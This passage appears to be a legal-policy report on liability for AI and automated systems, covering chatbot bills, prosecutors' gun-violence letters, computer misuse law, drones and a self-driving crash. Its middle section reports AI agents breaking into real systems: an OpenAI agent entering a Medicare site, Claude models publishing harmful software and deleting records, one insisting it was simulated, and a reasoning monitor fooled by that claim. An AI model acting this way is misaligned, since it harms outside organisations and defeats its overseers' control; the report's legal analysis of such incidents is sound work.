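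The drafting made the bill broader still. The bill excluded customer-service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants from its definition of a chatbot, but the offence was training "artificial intelligence", which it defined as almost any machine-based system. A company that trained a customer-service bot to speak in a human voice could therefore have been at risk of prosecution despite the exclusion. But a company like AlienChat might have escaped liability, because it wrote instructions for a finished model and the bill defined training as using data and other information to teach a system to learn.

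None of this became law. On 23 April 2026 the state Senate replaced the felony with an advisory council on AI. The House then replaced the council with a study by TACIR, a state commission that advises on relations between levels of government, and the Senate agreed the same day, according to LegiList's *SB 1493*. The governor signed the final version on 22 May, according to FastDemocracy. The study is due by 31 January 2027.

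Tennessee did pass a narrower law on one of the same subjects. Since 1 July 2026, it has barred developers and deployers from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, and people can sue over violations (LexBlog, 2026). A company can comply by changing its advertising, whereas the original felony might have required it to stop its chatbot from comforting people.

### The prosecutors' letters

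On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies to ask for better safeguards against gun violence. The prosecutors included the district attorneys of all five New York City boroughs. Their group, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, cited a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). Families have brought civil suits over several deaths linked to chatbots.

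The prosecutors want chatbots to refuse to explain how to build untraceable guns, modify firearms illegally or avoid background checks. If a user mentions firearms and shows violent or suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to switch to a crisis mode that the user cannot cancel by calling the conversation role play. They also want people to review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or mental health teams, and they want the companies to publish their firearm policies in one place and audit them. The letters criticise OpenAI for having no policy that requires it to alert the police when a user indicates a plan to hurt others.

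Automatic refusals would have been of limited use against the questions Ikner reportedly asked about campus hours and media attention, because answering them requires no information about weapons. A human reviewer might have connected the questions. But human review would also mean that strangers read the conversations of many innocent users, such as novelists and worried students, and perhaps that police visit some of them. OpenAI said in April that it was trying to balance safety against privacy and other civil liberties.

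The companies have no legal duty to do what the letters ask. But the letters could become evidence in a later recklessness case, because a company that received one can no longer say it was unaware of the general risk. Jurors would probably want more, such as proof that the company ignored a warning about a particular user or a specific flaw in its safeguards.

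## Computer misuse law and AI agents that break in

ChatGPT only answered the accused Florida gunman's questions, but an AI agent can carry out a forbidden act itself. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Legislators wrote computer misuse laws to punish human intruders and the people who supply them with tools. Both offences depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this break-in.

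### Punishing the intruder

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Its broadest offence covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and obtains information as a result. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read "exceeds authorised access" narrowly. It held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not committed the offence, because his job entitled him to use the database, even though his reason was improper.

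Parliament passed the British equivalent, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, to protect computer material from unauthorised access or modification. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function, intending to access a program or data, if they know the access is unauthorised. The intruder need not succeed or have a particular computer in mind. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

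Neither law makes liability depend on what software the intruder used. Suppose a security tester runs the same scanning program against two hospitals, only one of which has hired her. Her work for that hospital is lawful. She risks prosecution under section 1 if she uses the program to try to get into the other hospital's systems, even if she plans to report every flaw she finds, because good motives are not a defence.

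### Punishing the toolmaker

Section 3A of the British Act covers people who make, adapt, supply, offer or obtain tools for these crimes. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires member countries to have a similar offence but lets them opt out of parts of it. The United States has no general ban on making hacking tools, so prosecutors there usually have to rely on accomplice law, conspiracy or narrower offences, such as trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud.

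| Provision | Forbidden conduct | State of mind | Tool with defensive and criminal uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Act, main access offence | Unauthorised access that obtains information | Intentional unauthorised access | Lawful to use with the computer owner's permission |
| UK Act, section 1 | Making a computer perform a function to get access | Intent to get access, knowing it is unauthorised | Lawful to use with the computer owner's permission |
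| UK Act, section 3A | Making, adapting, supplying, offering or obtaining a tool | Intent that someone use it for an offence; for suppliers, believing this likely is enough | Supplier at risk if they expect misuse |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Making, selling, distributing or possessing a tool, among other acts | Intent that someone use it for an offence | Covered only if designed or adapted primarily for offences; authorised testing is exempt |

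The difference between intent and belief matters a great deal to a company that sells a general-purpose coding model, which can find a security flaw for an engineer who wants to fix it or a criminal who wants to exploit it. Article 6 does not cover the model, because its developer did not design it primarily for crime, but Section 3A does not contain the word "primarily". A developer with ten million customers can be almost certain that some of them will misuse the model, so on a literal reading it believes that criminal use is likely.

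Britain's Crown Prosecution Service has avoided that result through guidance that tells prosecutors to consider whether the tool was developed solely to commit computer crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels and whether many people use it lawfully. These factors protect mainstream AI companies, but the guidance does not bind courts. It is also unclear whether a company supplies an "article" when customers only send requests to a model on its servers. A working attack program that the model writes for a customer would fit the section more easily, because "article" includes data held in electronic form.

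Unlike Britain's ban on nudification tools, section 3A has no defence of taking all reasonable steps. A developer could still cite its filters in court as evidence that it did not expect criminal use.

### A ransomware writer in Japan

Japanese prosecutors have used a toolmaking offence against a man who relied on chatbots. Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki with no background in computing, used several generative AI services in 2023 to write a program that could encrypt a victim's files and demand cryptocurrency, according to Japanese press reports. He asked for the code in pieces without revealing what it was for. When police arrested him in May 2024, they had no reports of anyone losing data to the program.

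Japan's penal code makes it a crime to create a computer virus without a legitimate reason, intending to run it on other people's computers against their wishes. Investigators could tell what Hayashi's program could do by examining it, and he admitted that he had made it hoping to make money from ransomware. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years.

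If the offence had covered only intrusion, the police would have had to wait until someone was attacked. But the case was unusually easy to prove because Hayashi explained his purpose. If a suspect said he was studying how ransomware works, prosecutors would need other evidence, such as messages to accomplices or a list of targets. The AI companies were not defendants, and a charge of helping him would probably have failed because he had hidden his aim from their chatbots.

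### Security researchers who hold back

Security researchers do many of the same things as intruders, and some worry about prosecution. For a 2016 report, a group convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration surveyed 414 researchers about reporting security flaws to the companies responsible. Sixty per cent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company, but 92% said they generally coordinated disclosure in some way.

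In a 2020 British survey, 80% of respondents had worried about breaking the law while researching vulnerabilities or investigating attackers. The survey came from the trade association techUK and the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies to change the 1990 Act, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer it. Respondents who worried may still have done the work, and neither survey measured how many flaws went undiscovered because a researcher decided not to look.

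The US Justice Department responded to such concerns in May 2022 by telling federal prosecutors not to charge people under the 1986 Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money from the owner to keep quiet does not qualify. The policy is useful, but it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing under the same Act, and a later attorney general can withdraw it without congressional approval.

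In December 2025, UK security minister Dan Jarvis announced plans for a "statutory defence", according to Computer Weekly. But in February 2026 he was still describing an ongoing review, in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). That month, opposition MPs proposed an amendment that would have required ministers to review the need for a defence within a year of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becoming law, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). In May, the King's Speech included an update of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in a planned National Security Bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*.

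The planned defence was much narrower than researchers had hoped. People briefed on it told The Record, for its article *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, that it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop when they spotted a flaw, before confirming that it was real, even though system owners routinely ask for that confirmation before they fix anything.

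Researchers would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people were accredited, or 0.4% of a workforce of nearly 70,000. The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry representatives reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and have not reported trouble prosecuting hackers. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

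The draft also required researchers to carry out tests personally. The Record points out that the draft did not address AI agents, which many security firms now use to search for flaws. If an agent's work does not count as personal testing, a researcher could lose the defence by using the same technology that attackers use. But a defence covering everything an agent does would be hard to justify, because agents have repeatedly gone beyond what their operators intended.

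### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one such case from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then exploited a flaw in a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

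VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) notes that Medicare manages health data on more than 27 million people, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that the agent also accessed three other systems.

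Anthropic has disclosed four incidents involving different Claude models, all during exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, connected them to the internet.

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
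- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target because they had similar names. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

A fifth incident involving Claude took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express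 in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

In the Medicare breach and Anthropic's four incidents, the developer itself was running the agent. No outside customer was involved, so the developer could not blame a user's instructions.

### Looking for a guilty mind

Under Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access, a person must cause unauthorised access to restricted data, intend to cause it and know that it is unauthorised. Causation might be easy to prove against OpenAI's staff, because under the Australian criminal code a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. Starting the agent could be enough. Intention and knowledge might be harder to prove, because the staff had given the agent a lawful research task and nothing published so far suggests that anyone knew about the break-in while it was happening. OpenAI says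 the break-in was unintentional.

The staff who ran Anthropic's exercises wanted Claude to break into something, but they thought the target was a simulation. A person who believes they have permission to attack a computer does not know that the access is unauthorised. A charge under the British section 1 offence would fail for the same reason.

Krook calls this kind of result a responsibility gap, a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004 for harms caused by machines whose behaviour their makers cannot predict. In one of Krook's scenarios, which closely matches the Medicare case, a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it.

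Even if a court filled the gap by treating the model's reasoning as Anthropic's state of mind, the company might still not be convicted. According to Anthropic's investigation, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack. A human tester who honestly made the same mistake would probably not be guilty under section 1.

The case against Mythos 5 would be stronger. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a human, this would look like deliberately ignoring the obvious, which courts often treat as knowledge.

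Anthropic had trouble deciding what the model believed. In July it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards that belief. Analysis of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence that its statements did not match its internal state. Such evidence would be unlikely to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. If courts relied on models' written reasoning, they would also favour a developer whose model never wrote down its doubts.

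### Would recklessness be enough?

British and American computer misuse laws already punish some recklessness about damage, but not recklessness about unauthorised access. Section 3 of the British Act covers people who recklessly impair a computer, with a maximum of ten years in prison, but only if they know that what they are doing is unauthorised. The American offence of recklessly causing damage requires intentional unauthorised access. Neither offence covers a person who never intended the access.

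A new offence could punish anyone who recklessly lets an agent break into other people's systems. Each case would depend heavily on when the company learned of the risk. Anthropic had already described milder reckless behaviour in documents released with earlier models, and a prosecutor would quote them. But Anthropic says it found no sign of misconduct this severe in its checks before release, and it did not discover the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. For conduct before the summer of 2026, prosecutors might be able to prove only that the companies were careless.

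That excuse would be harder to make now. Anthropic first disclosed its incidents on 30 July, and any large developer that runs a similar test after reading about them knows the risk. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5 in a simulated version of its incident, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated correctly that the environment was simulated before they took the action, so they might behave better on the real internet. Still, a company that knew those figures and left such a model online without safeguards would struggle to call a break-in unforeseeable.

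The precautions do not seem expensive compared with the possible harm. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also tested several safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claims about a simulation as true. Such evidence would help a court decide whether a company had ignored a workable precaution.

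A recklessness offence would also affect people whose work benefits the public. The UK AI Security Institute put a model without safeguards online to learn what it could do. If its staff could go to prison when such a test went wrong, they might stop running realistic tests, and dangerous behaviour would be more likely to appear first when customers use a model. An exemption for tests that follow set containment rules would reduce that problem.

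### A duty to report

Reporting duties for data breaches usually fall on the organisation whose systems were breached, which may not know about the breach. In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned of the intrusion before the Australian government did.

The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching billions of agent runs. OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

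A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have removed almost all of the 29 days but none of the 54. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks identified this weakness when she told Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, that mandatory reporting must come with monitoring of agents while they run. Without a duty to monitor, a company could delay its duty to report by not looking for break-ins.

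A company can miss incidents even when it searches for them. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a set of runs with internet access that included a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million records, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look, and found no other incidents as serious.

A reporting offence would be comparatively easy to prove, because a company's own records show when it found the incident and when it told anyone. But it would punish only the failure to report a break-in, so a company that reported every intrusion promptly and did nothing to prevent the next one would comply.

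In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including measures to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. An amendment tabled on 19 October would help the government examine how such incidents happen, with details left to later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers will also consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches that result from insecure products (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The consultation could lead to some of the cost of an agent's break-in shifting to the company whose software had the flaw.

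### Australia's planned offence

OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Guardian report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked him on 10 November whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

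Albanese spoke as the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid official review, all of which it accepted. Under one, departments would consider two changes to the criminal law. The first is criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI regulation. The second is an offence for a company responsible for developing a model, if the model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government has committed only to exploring these options and has not published a bill.

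An offence of this kind would largely solve the problem of missing intent, because prosecutors would not need to find an employee who meant to break in. It would go further than Britain's offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud, which require somebody to have committed the underlying crime. It would therefore need a careful definition of harmful conduct, or it could cover a chatbot's bad medical advice as well as an agent's intrusion into a hospital's computer systems.

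Because the wording also makes the company's failure part of the offence, prosecutors would have to prove that its precautions were inadequate, unless Parliament says otherwise. Britain's failure-to-prevent offences instead require the company to prove that its procedures were good enough. The Australian approach is fairer to defendants but harder to enforce, because the best evidence is inside the company and often overseas.

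The proposal applies only to developers, so it would cover OpenAI, which built and ran the Medicare agent. But a bank that removed the safeguards from another company's agent and ran it on the internet might escape liability, while the developer would have to explain what it could have done. In Anthropic's incidents, the outside partner that built the faulty environment had not developed the model, so it would probably also fall outside the offence. A law that also covered whoever runs an agent would reach the party best placed to cut off its internet access.

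Australia's regulatory plans are more definite. The government will require AI companies to report breaches and will create a regulator, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. Companies would have to maintain security controls during development and after release, allow independent evaluation and notify the government quickly of incidents. The rules on development matter because the Medicare agent was an internal one that OpenAI had not released.

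The review also recommended exploring protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, modelled on existing Australian rules that limit how agencies can use information about cyberattacks. Such protection would make it safer for a company to search its records thoroughly, since whatever it found could otherwise become evidence against it. But if the protection covered the intrusion as well as the report, a company could avoid punishment for a reckless test by reporting it quickly.

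Australian experts disagree about how much criminal law would add. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to face criminal liability, because the companies are so rich that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". The offence the review suggested applies to companies, so executives would not be liable unless Parliament also made them so. Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, expects civil penalties to be much more useful, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. He compares the choice to workplace safety law, in which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges.

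Santow's model fits the 2026 incidents well. A regulator could have penalised a badly isolated test or a month's delay in reporting without proving intent. Prosecutors could then concentrate on a company that had seen its agents break into real systems and kept running them in the same way. Michael Duffy of Monash University warns that proving fault and working out which harms were foreseeable will still be difficult. Each incident that companies disclose makes foreseeability easier to establish, because every other developer can learn from it what can go wrong.

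## Drones and self-driving cars: the operator or the company

Australia may punish developers for what their agents do, but American drone law holds one named person responsible for each commercial flight. Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers drones under 55 pounds that people fly for work. Every such flight needs a "remote pilot in command" with a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). That pilot is directly responsible for the flight, even if a colleague has the controls. The drone must normally stay in sight and below 400 feet. People who fly for fun don't need a certificate, but they must pass a short safety test and stay out of restricted airspace.

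Owners must also register their drones with the FAA, unless a drone weighs 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less and they fly it only for recreation. The register is useful only if someone can match a flying drone to its entry, and the FAA has made manufacturers responsible for most of that work.

### A number plate that broadcasts

A drone with built-in Remote ID uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifying number, its own position and the position of its controller. According to *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, manufacturers generally had to build Remote ID into new drones from September 2022. Pilots had to comply a year later, although the FAA held off penalising them until March 2024. Owners of older drones can attach a separate module, which broadcasts where the drone took off but not where the pilot is now.

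A police officer near a stadium can pick up a drone's Remote ID signal on a suitable phone and use it to find the pilot. If the pilot has left, police can use the broadcast number to find the owner's name in the FAA's register, which the public cannot search. The manufacturer can be penalised for selling a drone that doesn't comply with the Remote ID rules, but those rules do not make it liable for where a customer flies.

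This duty on manufacturers raises the expected penalty for pilots without changing the fine. If an illegal flight carries a $20,000 fine and the chance of being caught is one in a thousand, the expected penalty is $20. If Remote ID raises that chance to one in fifty, the expected penalty rises to $400. The closest equivalent for an AI company is keeping records that connect an output to an account, which is apparently how xAI could sue a Grok user in Texas.

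The system has worked much less well in practice. In early 2024 only 25 FAA agents nationwide handled police requests for owners' names. They typically answered within 48 hours, while most drone flights last less than 35 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said the responses were too slow.

The FAA has since built a lookup tool for authorised users, and in March 2026 it showed local and state police an application that displays registration data for nearby drones. The Department of Homeland Security expected to finish its own application for police by August 2025, but GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

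Many registered drones may not broadcast at all. The FAA's April 2025 figures appear in *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), published by ASSURE, an alliance of universities that the FAA funds.

| Type of registration | Total | With Remote ID | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 | 415,095 | 207,665 | 50% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 139,166 | 31% |

These figures come from a register, so they don't measure how many drones broadcast in flight. Some owners without Remote ID may fly only at the sites where the FAA allows it, and others may have stopped flying. Even so, the figures suggest that a large part of the fleet still lacked Remote ID more than a year after the FAA's grace period ended. Range also limits the system, since most signals in the study came from within a mile of a sensor, according to Commercial UAV News, and the United States has no national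 network of receivers.

Where sensors exist, they detect many apparent violations. Of 6,037 flights with altitude data, 1,354 (22%) went above 400 feet. Some were probably lawful, since Part 107 lets pilots fly higher near tall structures. But the sensors detect only drones that broadcast Remote ID, so the sample omits anyone who disabled it to avoid detection.

Broadcasting reduces the privacy of law-abiding pilots too, because a stranger with a phone can find out where they are standing. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and privacy that no standard solution has yet resolved. It also warns that people can fake a drone's identity, which could send the police to the wrong owner.

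### How often the FAA punishes pilots

In its summary of enforcement in 2025, the FAA (2026) reported fines for 18 operations, from $1,771 to $36,770, and the suspension or revocation of eight pilots' licences. The largest fine was for flying near emergency aircraft at a wildfire in April 2023. The maximum is $75,000 per violation. According to the trade publication DroneXL (2026), none of the people fined held a Part 107 certificate or had registered their drones as required. If so, the FAA mostly fined people outside the licensing system, while it could suspend or revoke the licences of those inside it.

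Eighteen fines is very few for a country with nearly 2.9 million drones, a total based on FAA forecasts that GAO cites for 2025. At that time the FAA could also settle careless violations with advice or training, so it didn't necessarily ignore everyone else.

The FAA became stricter in January 2026, when it made legal action mandatory for flights that endanger the public, enter restricted airspace or further another crime. Its *Settlement Policy for Small Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Cases*, announced that April, offers eligible first-time violators a much smaller fine or shorter suspension if they accept it within ten days and give up their right to appeal. The FAA is accepting lighter penalties so that it can resolve more cases faster. This is probably a sensible approach to careless hobbyists, few of whom will have considered the $75,000 maximum fine, which the FAA rarely comes close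 to imposing.

### The collision over Pacific Palisades

On 9 January 2025, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. It hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane that the government of Quebec had sent. The two crew members landed safely, but the drone left a hole of about three by six inches in the left wing. The FAA had already banned drones from the area, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025).

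All firefighting flights stopped for about 30 minutes. The damaged aircraft was out of service for at least three days, according to *Drone Pilot Who Crashed into L.A. Fire Bomber in January Sentenced* (Epstein, 2025), or about five days, according to *Drone pilot agrees to plead guilty in collision that grounded aircraft* (Winton and Fry, 2025).

Akemann pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The offence covers reckless interference with a crewed aircraft, so prosecutors didn't need to show that he wanted to hit anything. In September 2025 a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, according to ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025). Prosecutors had asked for two more weeks in prison. He also had to do 150 hours of community service.

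KYMA's *Man who flew drone into a firefighting aircraft during Palisades Fire sentenced* reports a fine of $9,500 and restitution of nearly $150,000, so most of the money was compensation. Quebec and the repair company could therefore recover their costs without bringing a civil case. It helped that the defendant was a business executive, because a teenager with the same drone would not have had the money to pay.

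Remote ID may not have helped investigators find him. The drone was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, which weighs just under 250 grams in its standard form, and Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas* noted that it might not have had Remote ID. An FBI official told DroneDJ (2025) that investigators would have to work backwards to find out who owned it. Light drones are exempt only while the pilot follows the recreational rules, but a drone sold without a transmitter still won't have one if the pilot breaks those rules.

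The FBI also had wreckage to examine, which most offenders do not leave behind. Cal Fire, the state fire agency, counted 168 drone incursions over the Palisades and Eaton fires in a few days, compared with 125 over all wildfires from 2018 to 2024, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires*.

### DJI removes its flight blocks

DJI, the Chinese company that made Akemann's drone, had used geofencing since 2013. Its software stopped a drone from taking off in a restricted zone or flying into one, unless the user unlocked the zone or bypassed the block. On 13 January 2025, four days after the collision, DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that a pilot can dismiss. DJI (2025) said the change returned control to operators, in line with the principle that they bear final responsibility.

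The collision happened before the change, so the change cannot have caused it. The collision probably didn't prompt the change either, because DJI had been making the same update in Britain and several EU countries since January 2024 and said it had planned the American one months earlier.

DJI also gave a practical reason. A pilot with instant FAA approval to fly near an airport could still have to wait for DJI staff to review a separate application, and DJI said these delays affected emergency services. It added that regulators had not made geofencing compulsory despite having more than a decade to do so. The FAA confirmed that it does not require manufacturers to provide geofencing.

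The safety benefit of the blocks is harder to establish. All 168 incursions in Los Angeles happened while the blocks were still in place. The Daily Herald's *Drone's ease piercing of NY 'no-fly' zone underscores risks* reports that in an earlier collision between a DJI drone and a helicopter in New York, DJI's system had not told the pilot about the flight restrictions. Determined offenders also look for ways around such limits. AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch* reports that a man sentenced to four months in jail for flying a drone over a Californian space base had exchanged messages about hacking a drone's altitude limit.

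None of this counts the flights that the blocks prevented, which don't appear in any statistics. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said in Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* that there was substantial evidence that geofencing had contributed significantly to safety. He expected the change to matter most for pilots who know little about airspace. DJI replied that Europe had shown no sign of increased risk, but it published no figures. DJI's choice matters a great deal because the company made more than 96% of the drones that FAA-funded researchers detected, according to Unmanned Airspace.

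Akemann's lawyers said he had relied on DJI's geofencing and it had failed, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man admits to flying drone over Palisades Fire* (2025). Relying on a safeguard is a weak excuse for someone who sends a drone towards a wildfire and loses sight of it. In a letter to the judge, he accepted that the flight was irresponsible whatever his intentions. Still, the argument points to a problem with voluntary safeguards. A manufacturer that installs a safeguard pays for it, annoys some customers and gives users somebody to blame when it fails. If the law holds only the pilot responsible, the manufacturer has little legal reason to keep the safeguard.

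### What Europe requires of manufacturers

The EU regulates the product more closely. Under Delegated Regulation 2019/945, a manufacturer that sells a drone for ordinary low-risk use must show that the design meets technical standards and label the drone with a class from C0 to C4. Drones in classes C1 to C3 need built-in remote identification and "geo-awareness", a function that loads data on restricted airspace and warns the pilot of a possible breach. The lightest class, below 250 grams, needs neither. Importers and distributors must check products, and national authorities can have unsafe ones withdrawn from sale or recalled.

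A warning satisfies these rules. A manufacturer may add a function that physically keeps a drone out of certain areas, provided it doesn't make the flight less safe, but the regulation doesn't require one. DJI could therefore remove its blocks in Europe and still meet the standard. The EU requires warnings on most larger consumer drones, whereas an American manufacturer could drop them at any time. In both places the pilot remains responsible for the decision to fly.

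### Part 108: from the pilot to the company

Delivering parcels or inspecting a hundred miles of pipeline by drone is expensive if each drone needs its own pilot to watch it. The FAA has therefore proposed Part 108, rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes it as a separate pathway alongside Part 107, so a photographer with a single drone could keep flying under the existing rules.

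Under the proposal, the FAA would license companies through a permit or, for larger and riskier operations, a certificate. Each company would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, none of whom would need an FAA pilot's certificate. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FAA would expect the company to have training programmes, detailed records, staff who are fit for duty, and physical and computer security. Manufacturers would have to declare that their drones meet accepted standards.

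This would make enforcement easier. Inspectors can locate a permit holder and demand its records, and the FAA could ground its entire fleet by suspending the permit. The company also decides how many drones each coordinator supervises, which may affect safety more than anything a coordinator does during a flight. A coordinator responsible for twenty drones could hardly be called reckless for missing a problem with one of them.

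Some of the burden of avoiding collisions would fall on pilots of crewed aircraft. If their aircraft don't broadcast their position, they would have to give way to Part 108 drones in some circumstances, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA reopened the consultation on this point in January 2026.

The rule was not final in early December 2026. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025 and missed a presidential deadline of 2 April 2026. According to Ryan, the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July, and the statutory deadline was 7 December.

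### The Uber test driver

The same question is harder to answer for self-driving cars, because the person in the driving seat may be doing little of the driving. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the software made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and could not classify her as a pedestrian because she was not near a crossing. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for a second to avoid false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving, and had reduced test crews from two people to one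 a few months earlier.

The NTSB nevertheless found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture.

In March 2019, before the NTSB published those findings, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk announced that there was no basis for criminal liability for Uber. She did not give detailed reasons. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

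Vasquez was much easier to prosecute than Uber. A camera inside the car had filmed her looking down, so one video showed both the act and the carelessness. To convict Uber, prosecutors would have had to show that its decisions on braking, staffing and supervision together were a gross deviation from reasonable care, when there was no settled standard for testing such cars. Different employees had probably made those decisions, a common problem in proving a large company's state of mind.

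The result was still a poor way to prevent the next death. Uber knew, or should have known, that people lose concentration when they supervise a machine that usually works. It could have added a second crew member or an alarm for drivers who looked away, so it was the cheapest cost avoider for this risk. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. Vasquez partly fits that description, although she could have prevented the collision by watching the road, as Uber paid her to do.

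Uber faced some consequences. It suspended testing, lost its permission to test in Arizona and settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks.

### Britain's immunity for the person in the seat

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would move responsibility to the company in advance. The government must first authorise a vehicle as able to drive itself safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The safety principles behind that decision must aim for such vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

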